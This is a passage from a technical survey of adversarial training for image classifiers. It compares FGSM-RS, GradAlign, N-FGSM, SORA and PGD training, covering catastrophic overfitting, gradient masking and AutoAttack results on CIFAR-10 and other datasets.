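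The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their 110-layer networks. The iterative attack takes only five steps. The Carlini–Wagner column shows accuracy on 100 images under an ℓ∞ version of that attack, with up to 2,000 steps per setting.

| Training | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | Iterative FGSM, 4/255 | Carlini–Wagner, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 86.0% | 95.2% | 9.2% | 4% |
| Ensemble | 84.1% | 72.9% | 21.1% | 6% |
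| Cascade | 82.6% | 66.7% | 33.4% | 5% |
| Ensemble and penalty | 77.6% | 54.5% | 38.3% | 16% |
| Cascade and penalty | 82.4% | 69.1% | 42.5% | 15% |

With Step-LL training alone, a larger budget made FGSM less effective, which is one of the warning signs of masking. With either ensemble or cascade training, a larger budget made FGSM more effective, as it normally does. Na and colleagues argued that adversarial training does not mask gradients, because the gradient remains available and is only quickly distorted along the direction of the attack. But a gradient distorted in this way is of little use to an attacker, and so counts as masked.

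The cascade improved accuracy mainly against the short iterative attack. Under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 5% for cascade training without the penalty, about the same as for Step-LL training, and 15% with the penalty, about the same as for ensemble training with the penalty. Differences of one or two points are not meaningful with only 100 test images, so these results do not show that the cascade itself added robustness against a strong attack.

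Cascade training was one of the two defences in Athalye and colleagues' study that did not obfuscate gradients. They could not reduce its claimed accuracy of about 15% at ε = 0.015, but noted that this was modest, since PGD training kept more than 70% at the same ε. They attributed the modest claim to Na and colleagues having already tested the defence with a strong optimisation-based attack.

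## Random starts in single-step training, and sudden loss of robustness

Researchers had largely dismissed FGSM training when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived it in *Fast is better than free*. They started from an earlier method, "free" adversarial training, which uses each batch of images several times in a row, each time updating both the perturbation and the weights from a single gradient computation. Free training takes full steps of size ε, as FGSM does, yet its networks resisted PGD. One difference was that it starts each batch from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. Wong and colleagues guessed that any non-zero starting point would help, and chose a random one.

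Their method, which later papers call FGSM-RS, draws a random change δ₀ with every component uniform between −ε and ε. It takes one gradient step of size α from there and clips the result to the budget:

$$\delta = \Pi\big(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y))\big)$$

The weights then learn from x + δ. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts.

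| Training | Step size α | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, start from previous perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM, random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM, random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

As in other FGSM training, each pass through the data takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. With a learning rate that rises and then falls, and with lower numerical precision, Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes on one graphics card. The original PGD training code took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of this saving came from the changes to learning rate and precision, since PGD training with the same changes took only 17.5 minutes. On ImageNet at 2/255, FGSM-RS reached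 43.43% in 12 hours, compared with 43.28% in 52 hours for free training.

Wong and colleagues claimed that their method was as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for another network, but PGD training in Wong and colleagues' own set-up scored more than four percentage points higher.

The robustness was nevertheless real, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, an exact search method, to prove that for 96.8% of test images, no change within ε = 0.1 could fool a small network trained with FGSM-RS. The figure for PGD training was 96.7%. Accuracy under attack had been 97.53% and 97.66% respectively, so the attacks had missed adversarial examples for less than 1% of the images. The proof took too much computation at ε = 0.3, the limit used in training, where accuracy under PGD was 88.77% for FGSM-RS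 and 89.90% for PGD training.

Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM combines a random step with a gradient step, but training on its examples was far less reliable than Wong and colleagues' version. When Wong and colleagues ran R+FGSM training ten times on MNIST at ε = 0.3, robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs produced robust networks and others failed. Their own version averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation below one point.

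### The collapse during training

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without a random start. For about the first 22 epochs (passes through the training data), FGSM was almost as strong an attack as PGD, which produced an average loss at most 5% higher. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

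Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network does better on its training images than on new ones. Here the network overfits to the single-step attack used in training, and its accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images.

Records kept once per epoch miss most of the loss of robustness. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved weights every 25 batches and found that robustness collapsed within about 75 batches. In a coarser record, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11% in 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. There was a short warning in the preceding 200 to 300 batches, when the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32.

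The images became vulnerable at different times. Pan found that 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and that images on which the correct class had a narrow lead tended to fail first. In a second, independently trained network, the images failed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

The training loss does not reveal the sudden drop in robustness, because the network is getting better at the task it is trained on. Wong and colleagues therefore suggest running five steps of PGD on one training batch after each epoch and stopping when accuracy suddenly drops. With this check, FGSM training without a random start reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had stopped early.

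### Signs of masking in a collapsed network

One warning sign of masking is that a larger budget does not help the attacker. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network using FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255, which is close to the 8/255 step used in training. Vivek and Babu's FGSM-trained network had shown another sign, since FGSM examples made from other networks fooled it more often than those made from the network itself.

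PGD with ten or more steps still finds adversarial examples for nearly every image, using the network's own gradients. Very short attacks are less reliable. Pan found that accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during the collapse. The gradients are misleading near the image, but an attack with enough steps moves beyond that region.

The masking therefore does more harm in training than in evaluation. A standard PGD test reveals it immediately, but in training the FGSM examples are now nearly harmless, so the network is in effect training on clean images. Tramèr and colleagues described this degenerate minimum, and a random start does not always prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM-RS extended the range of safe budgets on CIFAR-10 only from 6/255 to 9/255, with robust accuracy at zero by 10/255.

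### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst change within the budget if the gradient is the same at every point the budget allows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the gradient was to constant by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The average cosine similarity between the two, which they call gradient alignment, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when the network lost its robustness.

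They then made the network pay for low alignment. Their method, GradAlign, adds this term to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{U}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n)}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is uniform noise within the budget and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so a network cannot lower the penalty just by making its gradients small. A penalty on gradient length also prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255 it gave 13.64% accuracy with a standard deviation of 11 points, while GradAlign gave 28.88% with a standard deviation below one point.

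| Training on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's accuracy to 44.54% at 8/255. It lowered the FGSM-RS network's accuracy by a similar amount, to 42.80%, so there is no sign that the GradAlign penalty merely made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find.

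The penalty makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires differentiating through a gradient. At 8/255 there is little reason to use it, since two-step PGD training gave slightly higher accuracy. At 16/255, two-step training also collapsed in some runs, and adding GradAlign to it raised the average accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the misaligned gradients to a single filter in a very small network. The network had one convolutional layer with four filters, and it suddenly lost robustness as the ResNet-18 had. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, so a tiny random change to the input switched many units on or off and altered the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

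### Whether noise adds variety, shortens the perturbation or keeps the loss linear

Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of a random start to more varied perturbations. FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε, and R+FGSM changes each by either ε or nothing, so a network can learn to resist only changes of those sizes. A uniformly random start also produces the sizes in between.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion objected that PGD training does not need this variety. When they pushed every pixel of the PGD training examples to the limit of the budget, accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training with a strong attack can therefore work without intermediate values, but training with a weak attack could still benefit from them.

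Their own explanation starts from the length of the perturbation. Clipping removes part of the gradient step, and for a uniform start the typical ℓ2 length is

$$\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With α = 1.25ε, the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, an FGSM-RS perturbation is about 89% as long as an FGSM perturbation. With α = 2ε, the two are equally long, and FGSM-RS collapsed. Shorter perturbations stay closer to the image, where the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate.

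If the length of the perturbation is what matters, FGSM with a smaller step and no random start should do as well as FGSM-RS. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% for FGSM-RS, so the random start was unnecessary in this setting. FGSM with the full 8/255 step reached 36.35%, even with early stopping.

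The MNIST runs by Wong and colleagues fit this explanation less well. The table also lists the typical length of each perturbation relative to FGSM's, calculated by assuming that the random start does not affect the sign of the gradient.

| Random start | Gradient step | Relative length | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 at every pixel (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 34.58% |
| ±0.15 at every pixel | 0.30 | 0.79 | 26.53% |
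| Uniform, up to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 72.92% |
| Uniform, up to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 86.21% |

The longest perturbations gave the most robust networks, and both uniform starts did much better than both fixed ones. On MNIST, the variety of the perturbations seems to have mattered more than their length.

A later method, N-FGSM, is harder still to reconcile with the length explanation. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues treat the noise as part of the image rather than part of the attack. They add noise η, take an FGSM step from the noisy image, and do not clip the result to the budget around the original:

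$$x' = x + \eta + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)$$

Without clipping, the noise can exceed ε without cutting the gradient step short. Even uniform noise of at most ε makes the total perturbation about 15% longer than FGSM's, yet N-FGSM prevents the collapse at budgets where FGSM-RS fails. Shortening the perturbation is therefore not the only way to avoid the collapse. *Make Some Noise* reports that larger budgets need stronger noise.

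*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) first replaces GradAlign's gradient-alignment penalty with one that takes less computation, which compares the network's outputs on adversarial examples made from clean and from noisy images. It then drops the comparison and keeps only the noise, with competitive results. This plausibly works because a network trained on attacks around many noisy points cannot easily keep a loss that curves sharply near the original image.

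Local linearity explains more of the CIFAR-10 evidence than the other two explanations, because GradAlign enforces it directly and prevents the collapse without changing the perturbation. But a random start does not always help. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM-RS collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy after three epochs, while FGSM without a random start kept 20.6%. They did not repeat these runs, which took a lot of compute, so the result may be due to chance. The random start also brought no gain on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255.

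### Weight drift

These experiments examine how the loss changes with the input, whereas Pan studied how the weights change during the collapse. Pan compared the weights of an FGSM-trained network with their moving average, which changes slowly because it depends mostly on past values. While the current weights lost their robustness, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under ten steps of PGD.

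Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights θ̄ to the current weights θ and recomputed the training attack at each point:

$$\theta(t) = \bar{\theta} + t\,(\theta - \bar{\theta}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

After the collapse, the training loss along this path stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD lost between 69% and 77% of its starting value. The training loss therefore does not push the weights back towards robustness. This agrees with the argument about degenerate minima, and also shows that no loss barrier separates the robust weights from those that mask gradients.

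The experiment does not explain why the weights move in this direction. Pan attributes the movement to random noise in the weight updates, which averaging would cancel out. But Pan also says that unmodified FGSM training has a steady bias that eventually moves the average too.

The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combines this with a training loss that penalises differences between the logits of clean and adversarial images. Training with this loss collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none with them.

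Only one of the four protected runs triggered a reset, so the evidence for the remedy comes largely from a single random seed. On that seed, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.61% with the 8-point threshold and 49.99% with a reset at a fixed epoch. A 10-point threshold triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and accuracy ended at 7.94%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

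### A trigger in the perturbation

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern to some training images so that the network learns to associate it with a class. On this account, FGSM perturbations carry a weak pattern that depends on the correct class, and the network learns to use it to predict the label. Kurakin and colleagues had explained label leaking in much the same way.

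To test this, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM directions for each class and rewarded the network when a new direction differed from its class average. The sign function has no useful derivative, so this reward can affect the weights only if the gradient calculation replaces the sign function with something smoother. With the extra term, FGSM-RS no longer collapsed on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Its final accuracy rose from zero to 33.99% under ten steps of PGD, and to 14.76% under AutoAttack.

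The result shows that making perturbations within a class less alike can prevent the collapse. It does not establish that the network relied on a trigger, because the same term also makes the attack more varied. Zhao and colleagues also found that the perturbations of different classes were clearly separate before the collapse and overlapped completely afterwards. They take the overlap as evidence of a separate pathway for adversarial inputs, but a class-specific trigger should, if anything, have kept them separate.

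Treatments for backdoors did help. One epoch of training on clean images restored stable training in a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to return. Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks had some weights far from the average size in their layer. A penalty on these outliers kept training stable in all three runs, but an ordinary penalty on large weights did not. This finding would also be compatible with weight drift or the noise-amplifying filter in the four-filter network.

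### Curvature and the size of the step

Teymourian and colleagues take the uneven effect of FGSM at different step sizes as evidence that the network overfits to one perturbation size. Their method, SORA, estimates how far a step can go before the loss starts to fall. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a trial step of size α₀ along p. If the loss is quadratic along p, its slope changes at a constant rate, from ‖g‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of g) at the start to p·g′ after the trial step. The slope reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at

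$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - p\cdot g' / \|g\|_1}$$

If the slope has hardly changed, α* is large and SORA uses the maximum step of 2ε. If the slope has dropped a lot, the step is shorter. Training already computes both gradients, so estimating α* adds almost no computation. SORA averages the estimate over earlier batches and gives each colour value a random step between zero and α*.

The cosine similarity between g and g′ also gives an early warning. In one run it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

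The most informative test used PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which single-step training collapses easily. SORA kept 45.56% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Without the adaptive step size it kept 17.23%, but without the random variation between colour values it still kept 45.35%. Adapting the step to the curvature was much more important here than random variation. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so its results there provide little evidence about the effect of adapting the step.

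You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the training loss. With Z(x) for the logits and ℓ for the cross-entropy loss as a function of the logits, they replace the loss on the adversarial example with

$$\ell(Z(x)) + \big(Z(x+\delta)-Z(x)\big)\cdot\nabla_Z\,\ell(Z(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\big\|Z(x+\delta)-Z(x)\big\|_2^2$$

This expression is never smaller than the loss it replaces. Its last term resembles adversarial logit pairing. The factor of ¼ follows from a limit on how sharply cross-entropy can curve as the logits change. Networks trained this way had a flatter loss around 1,000 test images.

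The bound applies to the perturbation δ that the training attack finds, not to the worst one within the budget, so it cannot compensate for a poor attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign, but lowered it from 43.34% to 38.48% for FGSM-RS. A possible reason, according to You and Lee, is that FGSM-RS's perturbations are often misleading and that smoothing the loss around them does harm. The bound can therefore improve training that already works, but it does not explain why the collapse begins.

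The explanations based on weight drift, a trigger and curvature are compatible. The weights could drift to values at which the loss curves sharply around each image, and the network might use a class-specific pattern to produce that curvature. None of the 2026 experiments isolates what starts the process.

### Robustness under AutoAttack

At 8/255, the best single-step methods now match multi-step training on the usual small-image datasets. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies from the benchmark that Pan uses, which tests the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD. This early stopping hides many collapses, including those of FGSM without a random start.

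| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Averaging the weights improves PGD training by six points on CIFAR-10, so a single-step method has to match the averaged version to equal multi-step training. Pan's method does so in about half the training time. FAB and Square Attack, the parts of AutoAttack that do not follow the loss gradient as PGD does, found no further errors in networks trained with Pan's method, which is good evidence against gradient masking.

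The results do not carry over to every dataset. On PathMNIST at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured an accuracy under AutoAttack of 1.90% for N-FGSM and 35.54% for SORA. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they measured 15.52% for N-FGSM and 18.56% for SORA.

Much less robustness remains at a perturbation size of 16/255, judging by the accuracies Zhao and colleagues report under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. FGSM-MEP is a variant of FGSM training that starts from perturbations accumulated over earlier epochs.

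| Training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 12.63% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS with outlier penalty | 15.72% | 15.70% |
| FGSM-MEP | 12.39% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-MEP with outlier penalty | 22.47% | 22.21% |
| GradAlign | 17.02% | 0.00% |

GradAlign collapsed in all three of these runs, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had measured 20.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training with the same perturbation budget. They also found that GradAlign fails at 16/255 if λ is too small, so the settings may explain the difference.

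Short attacks overstate robustness especially badly at this budget. The FGSM-RS network with the outlier penalty kept 36.21% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, 22.70% under 50 steps and 15.70% under AutoAttack. For larger budgets, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report only PGD results. GradAlign did not collapse at 32/255, but its accuracy was 23.07% on clean images and 12.93% under attack, compared with 10% for random guessing.

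## Training on multi-step adversarial examples

Mądry and colleagues introduced PGD training, the standard against which researchers measure the single-step methods. They look for weights that keep the loss low under the worst allowed change to each image, and use PGD to approximate that change. If the average worst-case loss were close to zero, hardly any image would have an adversarial example within the budget, whatever the attack.

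On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each update of the weights works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of 2/255 from there.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using only the final perturbed images, and update the weights.

On MNIST the attack takes 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. Training doesn't need restarts, because each image gets a new random start every epoch.

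The last step relies on Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory. If δ* is the worst change to an image, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

so an update that lowers the loss at the worst point also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Networks with ReLUs have kinks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede both points, but report that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the loss on PGD examples would also fall if the network were learning to mask its gradients from PGD.

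### Why many steps leave less room for masking

In the one-dimensional example from the discussion of FGSM training, FGSM always moved the input from 0 to 1 and missed the peak in the loss at −1. PGD with a uniformly random start reaches −1 whenever it starts to the left of the low point at −0.1, which happens 45% of the time. The chance of missing the peak in ten consecutive epochs is about 0.25%, so training would soon have to reduce the loss there.

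In this example, the attack succeeds because of the random start, and a single long step from the same starting point would work equally well. The extra steps matter when the gradient changes direction along the way. To mask its gradients from seven-step PGD, a network needs a loss surface that misdirects the attack after each step, from most starting points. Such a surface is much harder to produce than a small bend around each clean image.

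Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of such a surface by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, so the attack had found many separate maxima with similar losses. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, by contrast, for some images only a few starts had reached a high loss.

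They conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find points with much higher loss than PGD does, and that robustness to PGD therefore means robustness to all such attacks. They acknowledge that their search could have missed isolated points with much higher loss. The box of allowed perturbations has 2³⁰⁷² corners in 3,072 dimensions, so 100,000 starts sample very little of it.

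The argument also depends on the inner attack staying strong throughout training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD training sometimes collapsed at 16/255, so taking more than one step is not enough by itself.

### The first results

The table shows the accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The transferred examples come from a second PGD-trained copy or from a normally trained copy.

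| Attack | Gradients from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD with Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | The network itself | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | PGD-trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Ordinary copy | 86.0% |

Stronger attacks lowered accuracy more, and white-box attacks lowered it more than transferred ones, as expected when gradients are useful. Changing the loss function made little difference. Accuracy also fell as the perturbation budget grew.

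The MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, 93.2% after 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% after 100 steps with 20 restarts. The stronger search found some additional adversarial examples, but not many.

Network size mattered. Very small networks could learn the task from clean images, but when trained with PGD they learned only to give every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust boundary has to avoid the whole box of allowed changes around each image, which takes a more complicated shape than separating the images alone. This may partly explain why Kurakin and colleagues gained nothing from iterative examples on ImageNet.

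### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, and their results let us compare multi-step adversarial training with other methods whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The table gives accuracy under their attacks. Perturbation budgets are ℓ∞ unless marked, and ℓ2 budgets are given as root-mean-square changes per pixel.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Obfuscation | Accuracy |
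|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered gradients | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Shattered gradients | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, 0.005 (ℓ2) | Shattered gradients | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Stochastic gradients | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | Stochastic gradients | 0% |
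| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Vanishing gradients | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 (ℓ2) | Vanishing gradients | 55% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | None | 15% |

Both defences without obfuscated gradients train on adversarial examples. The figures for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend are for each defence used on its own, although their designers also combined them with adversarial training. Local intrinsic dimensionality detects adversarial examples, and its inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence.

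PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model to replace the input with a similar, more typical image before classification. For Defense-GAN, adversarial examples exist even among the images the generator can produce, so a perfect version of the defence would fail completely. The real version searches for the replacement image imprecisely, and this imprecision disrupted the attack on 55% of images. Adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network gave no more robustness than PGD training alone.

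Athalye and colleagues give two reasons for believing that PGD training does not obfuscate gradients. Their optimisation-based attacks succeeded on some images but did not bring accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and the original evaluation had already included tests for all five warning signs. The first reason is weak evidence by itself, since an attack can also succeed on part of a test set when gradients are partly masked. The second is stronger, because those tests could have exposed masking and did not. Still, the 47% accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and slightly looser than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured.

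They caution that adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet and that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other norms. Later work has largely overcome the first problem but not the second.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding shows what can happen when adversarial training uses a weak inner attack. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They replaced each colour value x with a list of l ones and zeros, in which

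$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l$$

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to x usually leaves the code unchanged but sometimes makes it jump, so the encoding has no useful gradient. The designers therefore wrote their own iterative attack, LS-PGA, which searches over the discrete codes, and ran it for seven steps during adversarial training.

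The resulting network had 80% accuracy under LS-PGA at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, far more than any PGD-trained network of the time. But adversarial examples computed on an ordinary PGD-trained network lowered its accuracy to 67%. This transfer attack was stronger than the white-box attack, which is a warning sign of masking.

Athalye and colleagues applied their remedy for shattered gradients, with a ramp as the smooth approximation:

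$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

The ramp has a slope of 1 wherever x is above the threshold, so the gradient can pass through to the pixel. This attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the 47% achieved with plain PGD training. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell from 50% under LS-PGA to 0% under the new attack.

LS-PGA was a weak attack because it followed poor gradients. It took as many steps as the PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training, so the number of steps was not the problem. Athalye and colleagues conclude that the network had adapted to LS-PGA and could not resist the stronger attack. The encoding therefore inflated the measured accuracy and also weakened the adversarial examples used in training.

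### Accuracy under AutoAttack and later attacks

Since 2018, stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy of PGD-trained networks by a few percentage points. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a recent measurement in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, with and without A3, a small module that rescales the network's internal activations. All attacks in the table allow perturbations of up to 8/255.

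| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.04% | 49.12% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| PGD with A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

Networks trained with plain PGD are about five points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. For a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, accuracy fell from 51.58% to 48.18%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a newer attack, BETA, matches AutoAttack. By comparison, stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of label-smoothed networks from about 75% to almost zero.

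The A3 module shows why the weaker attacks are still a poor guide to new variants. It appears to add 9.5 points under 20 steps of PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues made the module differentiable to avoid obfuscated gradients, but the Carlini–Wagner attack still beat 100 steps of PGD by almost five points on the A3 network, while doing slightly worse than PGD on the plain one. One would expect this if the module made the cross-entropy gradient less useful.

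In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain a public ranking based on AutoAttack. To exclude defences that merely obstruct gradients, they accept only networks that have generally non-zero gradients, give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when classifying. They also welcome adaptive attacks and aim to show the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each network.

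These extra attacks appear to have mattered for MeanSparse, which alters a trained network by suppressing small deviations of its activations from their mean. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse networks as the most robust by AutoAttack accuracy in all four categories. RobustBench's own tables give lower figures for the same networks. The last column shows RobustBench's figures for networks with the same design and almost identical clean accuracy, but without MeanSparse.

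| Benchmark and network | MeanSparse, Bunzel's figure | MeanSparse, RobustBench | Without MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, WideResNet-70-16 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, Swin-L | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.56% |

The most likely explanation is that RobustBench includes the results of adaptive attacks and Bunzel's figures do not. If so, the apparent gain from MeanSparse came from activations that made gradients harder to follow, and it disappeared once attackers accounted for those activations. The robustness of the underlying adversarially trained networks did not depend on MeanSparse.

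### Overfitting and extra training images

PGD training has its own form of overfitting, called robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a ResNet-18 trained with ten steps of PGD. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on test images jumped, then fell for the rest of training. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the model loses robustness only on new images, and the loss does not involve masked gradients. Stopping training early limits the loss, but using more training images addresses its cause.

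RobustBench lets readers compare several sources of extra training images on one network design, WideResNet-70-16. Gowal and colleagues trained it in 2020 with and without additional photographs. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi and colleagues used additional photographs or images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. Gowal and colleagues then used 100 million generated images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues used almost the same training method as Rebuffi and colleagues but generated images with EDM, a newer diffusion model.

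| Extra images for CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gowal, 2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Photographs (Gowal, 2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Photographs (Rebuffi, 2021) | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Generated, older model (Rebuffi, 2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Generated, older model, 100 million (Gowal, 2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Generated, EDM (Wang, 2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

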